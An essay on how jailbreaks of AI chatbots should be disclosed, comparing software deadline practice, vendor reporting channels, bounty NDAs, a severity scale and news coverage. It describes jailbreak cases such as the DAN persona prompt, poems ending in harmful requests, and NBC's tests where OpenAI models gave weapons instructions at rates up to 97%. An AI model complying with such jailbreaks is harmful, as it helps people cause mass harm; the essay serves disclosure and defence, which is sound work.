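Google Project Zero (2019) adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors set the timing. Vendors had taken over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day extension, for a total of 96.9%. The team had to publish only 60 flaws without a fix, so the deadline worked mostly through the threat of publication.

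These are the team's own figures, and it had no comparable set of flaws without a deadline. It also understands that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing each vulnerability report within about a week of making it. Willis (2025) explains that companies often build products from other companies' components, and that users are safe only once a fix has passed down the whole supply chain to their devices. An early notice lets everyone in the chain prepare. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the recipient, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, without technical details. In November 2026 the newest entries were three reports sent to Apple on 30 October, with deadlines on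 28 January 2027.

Reporters could use this format for jailbreaks. They could write, "A researcher told the company about a jailbreak on 1 March and has had no reply," which puts pressure on the company without giving copycats a prompt to paste. Project Zero justifies early notices by arguing that all complex software has flaws, so attackers learn little from hearing that one more exists. The same is true of chatbots, because AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

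### Where the software rules fit badly

Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that its reports are hard to turn into attacks. The team usually describes one link in a chain of several flaws, and an attacker would need considerable skill to build the rest. A jailbreak prompt, however, may need no further work. If a deadline passes without a fix, a researcher who has found a serious jailbreak should therefore announce that it exists and remains unfixed, but keep the text private. CERT/CC announced a similar policy in 2000, when it said it would publish flaws after 45 days whether or not a patch existed but would keep withholding exploit code, as Government Technology reported.

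For a hosted chatbot, the 30-day wait after a fix gives researchers time to test whether reworded versions of the jailbreak still work. The wait protects users of other software by giving them time to install the fix, but chatbot users have nothing to install. If the model is open-weight, promising to publish "after the fix" amounts to promising never to publish, because no fix reaches the copies people have already downloaded.

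Another of Project Zero's rules could be dangerous if researchers applied it literally to AI. When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the team treats it as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. Many AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, but they do so as much for administrative reasons as because of how dangerous the jailbreaks are. A researcher should not publish a working weapons jailbreak just because the company had no channel for reporting it.

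The two organisations also disagree about sharing a report before publication. CERT/CC often shares it with vendors whose products are not vulnerable if they can contribute to a solution. Project Zero refuses requests to share reports this way by default, because it has seen leaks and slower patches when more people knew. CERT/CC's practice makes more sense for a jailbreak like Inception, which worked on eight services, since each company has to build its own defence. But a prompt is short and easy to pass on, so each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

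For a hosted model, 45 days is a reasonable default wait before publishing, because retraining a classifier can take several weeks. Ninety days would be generous for a company that can update its safeguards centrally. If people are already using the jailbreak to cause harm, a week is long enough to wait before warning the public, but that harm doesn't justify printing the prompt.

### Where a finder can send a report

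All of this assumes that someone at the company reads the report. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% (about 95) offered no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

Large developers also differ in how they handle jailbreak reports. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, reviewed the developers' procedures in AI Frontiers in August 2026. They found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

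Google's explanation is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. The company relies on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and have nowhere to describe the jailbreak method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's premise, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

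SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed it about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. That is one person's experience, but this kind of silence leads researchers to contact reporters.

One possible reason for such silence, according to the essay, is fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a company that documents its model's risks creates a record that could later help someone sue it for negligence. If lawyers at AI companies think this way, a private report might make a company more cautious about replying without slowing the fix. Nothing in the essay shows that this happened at xAI.

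### Proposals to adapt disclosure to AI

In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far the software approach can help with jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. They discuss two types of programme, one that pays a bounty for bypasses and one that simply accepts reports of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their advice:

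- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as a success.
- Look for weaknesses internally, and deal with the ones already known, before inviting outsiders.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID.

Sharing the exact conversation matters more for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An engineer who can open that conversation does not have to guess whether the company has already fixed the problem or the model happened to refuse that time.

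The two bodies support such programmes but don't expect them to make a model safer automatically. Sorting the reports takes a lot of staff time. In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe relays their warning that a company without mature security processes may mishandle the reports it receives. The two bodies also left open some of the hardest questions, including how public a programme should be and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models.

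Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund the companies support. It would also publish figures on how often people found jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes took.

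Those figures would be the first systematic data on time to fix, which outsiders now piece together from news stories and company statements. The clearinghouse does not exist yet. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities took a first step in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, but AI companies are not obliged to respond.

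### What news outlets printed

Journalists' own rules are much less specific. Under the 2014 revision of the code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, reporters should "provide access to source material when it is relevant and appropriate". Under the heading "Minimize harm", they should also weigh the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort (SPJ 2014). A jailbreak prompt is source material that can cause harm, so the two duties conflict, and the code includes neither a deadline nor a way to resolve the conflict.

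Stories in 2023 mostly favoured giving readers access to the prompts. Vice quoted the opening of a DAN prompt and explained the threat that the fifth version added. The prompt was already popular on Reddit, and Vice reported that OpenAI seemed to have added extra filters, so the quotation probably did little harm. It also showed readers how closely a jailbreak can resemble ordinary conversation. Inverse printed a longer passage from a newer version, chosen to give readers "the gist". Shortening a prompt this way is riskier because it keeps the part a copycat needs.

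Fortune (2023) described a persona exploit in one sentence and quoted the chatbot's advice on picking a lock. Neither gave away much, since the description was brief and lock-picking guides are easy to find. But the story also named JailbreakChat, where readers could find prompts for much more harmful requests. An editor who checks only the quoted text can miss a name or link that would help an attacker more than anything else in the article.

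In October 2025 NBC News handled a more serious jailbreak with more care. Its reporters tested four OpenAI models and got hundreds of answers with instructions for explosives and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) gave the results for each model:

| Model | Share of attempts in which the jailbreak worked |
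|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% (20 tests) |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b, both open-weight | 97.2% (243 of 250) |

NBC withheld the specifics of the jailbreak prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the flaw in several of its models. It also left out the dangerous instructions but outlined the order in which its reporters sent their messages. The latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok all refused when the reporters tried the same jailbreak on them.

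These results gave the public information that the prompt would not have. ChatGPT switched free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so people who thought they were using the well-protected model could end up on one that failed about half the time. An attacker could use the same detail to decide which model to target. It was still worth publishing, because users and regulators couldn't otherwise have known that the protection depended on how many messages someone had sent.

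The jailbreak failed in all 20 tests of GPT-5, but the model might still have been somewhat vulnerable, because a jailbreak that works 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Readers can work this out because NBC published the number of tests. NBC also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten of the answers about biological weapons. She found that individual steps often appeared correct but that the complete instructions would be unlikely to work. The percentages therefore show how often the models complied, but not how useful their answers were.

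The account of NBC's contact with OpenAI is less exact. NBC sent its findings after OpenAI asked for vulnerability submissions in August, and the story was out by 10 October, when Abdullahi (2025) wrote about it in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*. OpenAI could have had anything from a few days to ten weeks to act before the story ran. It replied that it was constantly refining its models but did not announce a fix for this jailbreak. If NBC had published the date it sent its findings, readers could have judged whether OpenAI was slow or had barely had time to start.

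NBC could also never publish its prompt if it waited until the prompt no longer worked on any model, because the two most vulnerable models were open-weight. Permanent secrecy is probably right for instructions on weapons of mass destruction.

A story about a jailbreak needs to reveal little about the prompt, as Axios showed in July 2026. Its reporter read Mindgard's prompt for Grok, tried it, and told readers only that it was simple and never explicitly asked for the images it produced. Malwarebytes declined to link to Mindgard's post about the ChatGPT version, but explained the trick in its own summary, which gave away most of what a reader would need, as with the grandma exploit.

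### The poems that stayed private

The best-known case of researchers holding back a jailbreak is Icaro Lab's poetry study. The team wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending with an explicit request for something harmful. Farrant (2025) reports that the team withheld the poems because people could easily replicate them.

The researchers published what they called a sanitised version of the attack, a verse about a baker that asks for nothing dangerous. WIRED printed it in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. This is a useful compromise because readers can see what the attack looks like while the wording that worked on real requests stays private. But nobody can use the verse to check the team's success rates.

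Almost anybody could write such a poem, so withholding the originals only kept 20 tested prompts from people unwilling to write their own. It also hindered other researchers relatively little, because they could write new poems and test the general claim, even if they couldn't reproduce the exact figures. Withholding a long and intricate prompt would protect more people, but it would also make the result much harder for outsiders to check.

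The response was mostly publicity. Anthropic, the only company that had replied to the team, said it was reviewing the findings, according to eWeek. Futurism covered the study when it appeared and again the next month, when Landymore's headline focused on the secrecy and used the word "incantations". Researchers who want to limit copycat use should expect that calling a prompt too dangerous to release will attract the readers they are worried about. A plain sentence in the methods section ("we have sent the prompts to the companies and are not publishing them") would have served the same purpose with less drama.

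### Anthropic's severity scale

Decisions like these depend on how dangerous a jailbreak is, and finders, companies and reporters often judge that differently. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in the summer of 2026 to give companies and governments a common way to describe it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners who contributed. The scale covers only jailbreaks for hacking and has four axes:

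- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth.** On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
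- **Ease of weaponization.** Once attackers have the technique, how much effort and skill with language models do they need to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can attackers obtain the technique in the first place?

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak that produces code impressive to professional hackers but takes days of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain is lower when the output mixes good and bad results, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.

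Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is informational.

Staff may raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is expected for a jailbreak, if the jailbreak combines dangerously with another unfixed flaw, or if a single output is alarming enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

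Publishing a confidential technique raises its discoverability score from zero to the maximum. If a jailbreak's total score was already close enough to the boundary, a news story that prints the prompt can move it to a higher level even though the model and the technique haven't changed.

A technique also gets full marks on the scale if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. If a jailbreak like the poetry method worked for hacking, it would score high whether or not its authors withheld the details. Reporters can apply the same test before printing a detail by asking whether a motivated reader could find or invent it in an afternoon.

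If Anthropic assigns engineers to higher-rated jailbreaks first, publishing a jailbreak will speed up the response, but partly by making the jailbreak more dangerous. A frustrated researcher could exploit this by posting a prompt to raise its rating. The company could also blame a high rating on whoever published the prompt, even if they published because the company was slow to act. Printing the dates of the private report and the company's replies would help readers see which had happened.

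### Checking a claim when the prompt is secret

If a reporter withholds the prompt, readers have to trust that it worked. Companies can then dispute the story, and outsiders cannot test who is right.

Publishing more does not always settle whether a jailbreak worked. Soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker behind the Godmode GPT, announced on X that he had "liberated" the new model. He posted screenshots of its answers and what he presented as its system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. Screenshots show that a model produced text on a sensitive topic, but readers can't tell whether that text got past a safeguard unless they know what the company meant to block and whether the model would have answered a plain question the same way.

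A better remedy is to let a few qualified people see everything. Anthropic reviewed the evidence for Amazon's Fable 5 technique with the government and Amazon, and named the weaker models that had found the same vulnerabilities. Outsiders could then examine a specific claim, although the public never saw the prompt. All three parties had a stake in the outcome, so an independent tester would have been more convincing.

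A newsroom can do something similar on a small scale by giving the full prompt to a researcher who has no connection with the source, asking for several dozen attempts on named versions of the model, and printing the number of successes. It should also test a plain version of each request, without the jailbreak. If the model answers the plain version just as often, the jailbreak made no difference, and the newsroom may have a different story to write.

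People who have the full prompt can also keep testing after publication. In February 2026 Mindgard published another technique for getting ChatGPT to make sexual images. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI announced a fix, but Mindgard adjusted the prompt and still got images that should have been blocked. A reporter who keeps the prompt can ask for a retest a month after the story, when the company is no longer focused on the problem.

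### Bounties that require silence

Reporting a jailbreak privately is much less useful to the public if the finder may never discuss it. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it gives express consent. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

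Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public. The companies grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in grading them low. A participant who disagrees with a grade can't take the case to a reporter. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Some researchers apparently stay away for these reasons. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most reactions on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one person in the field wrote that signing was "a lot to ask".

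If a company announces a bounty and no jailbreaks become public, the model may have held up well, or the people who broke it may have signed nondisclosure agreements. Reporters should ask the company how many valid reports it received and whether participants are free to answer that question too.

The companies have a good reason for some secrecy, because a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm if it became public before a fix. Bounties also let finders earn money legally from a discovery that criminals might otherwise buy. The critics agree that an NDA should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but they want narrower agreements that would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and warn governments and other affected companies at any time.

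Anthropic already runs a programme much like that for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can submit a report through HackerOne without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it opened this channel because of the pressure that followed the Fable 5 suspension. Their reasoning is that biological risks are at least as severe, yet reports about them are still under the stricter terms. But Anthropic may keep those terms because biological risks are so severe.

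For now, someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide before reporting it whether they might later want to talk to a journalist. CERT/CC advises people to check whether a reporting programme involves an NDA, and to consider the legal implications, before they submit. Anyone who wants to keep the option of talking to a journalist should go through CERT/CC or an open channel, though they will probably not get a bounty.

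### Sources that sell testing

Many jailbreak stories start with companies whose business is testing AI systems. Mindgard supplied the ChatGPT and Grok stories, and gave the Grok story to Axios as an exclusive. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios he largely suspected that people would find "worse stuff" with more time. An alarming forecast from someone who sells the remedy needs at least as much checking as an AI company's assurance that its product is safe.

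0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, provides a clearer example. Its *One Jailbreak Made Headlines* attributes the suspension of Fable 5 to Pliny's viral post, although officials and Anthropic trace it to Amazon's private report. The 0DIN post also announces that 0DIN had 11 working jailbreaks for the model, and recommends 0DIN's own scanner for finding more. A reporter who relied on the 0DIN post would have attributed a government order to publicity that apparently did not cause it.

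The post's figures are more useful than its history. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5. This decline is good news for Anthropic and would not obviously frighten customers. But the suspension cut the Fable 5 tests short, so some of the drop from 91 to 11 may be due to less testing time, and 0DIN itself calls 11 a minimum.

A commercial interest doesn't make a finding false, and companies like these often have the skill and patience to find what others miss. Non-profits and critics have interests too. Gleave's organisation tests models for OpenAI and other developers, and Barton-Cooper looks for the kind of jailbreak that a better-funded bounty system would pay for. Their essay discloses both facts, which is enough for an opinion piece. A news story should disclose its sources' interests in the paragraph that introduces them.

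Google has faced this objection for years, because its Project Zero team publishes flaws in competitors' products. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Ian McKellar pointed out that Google gains when people lose confidence in a rival. He also noted that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, and thought that treating Google like everyone else was critical to the team's credibility. A testing company usually has no chatbot of its own to list. The closest it can come is to give a reporter the prompt to try. When Mindgard did this with Axios, Grok refused the prompt, and Axios reported that too.
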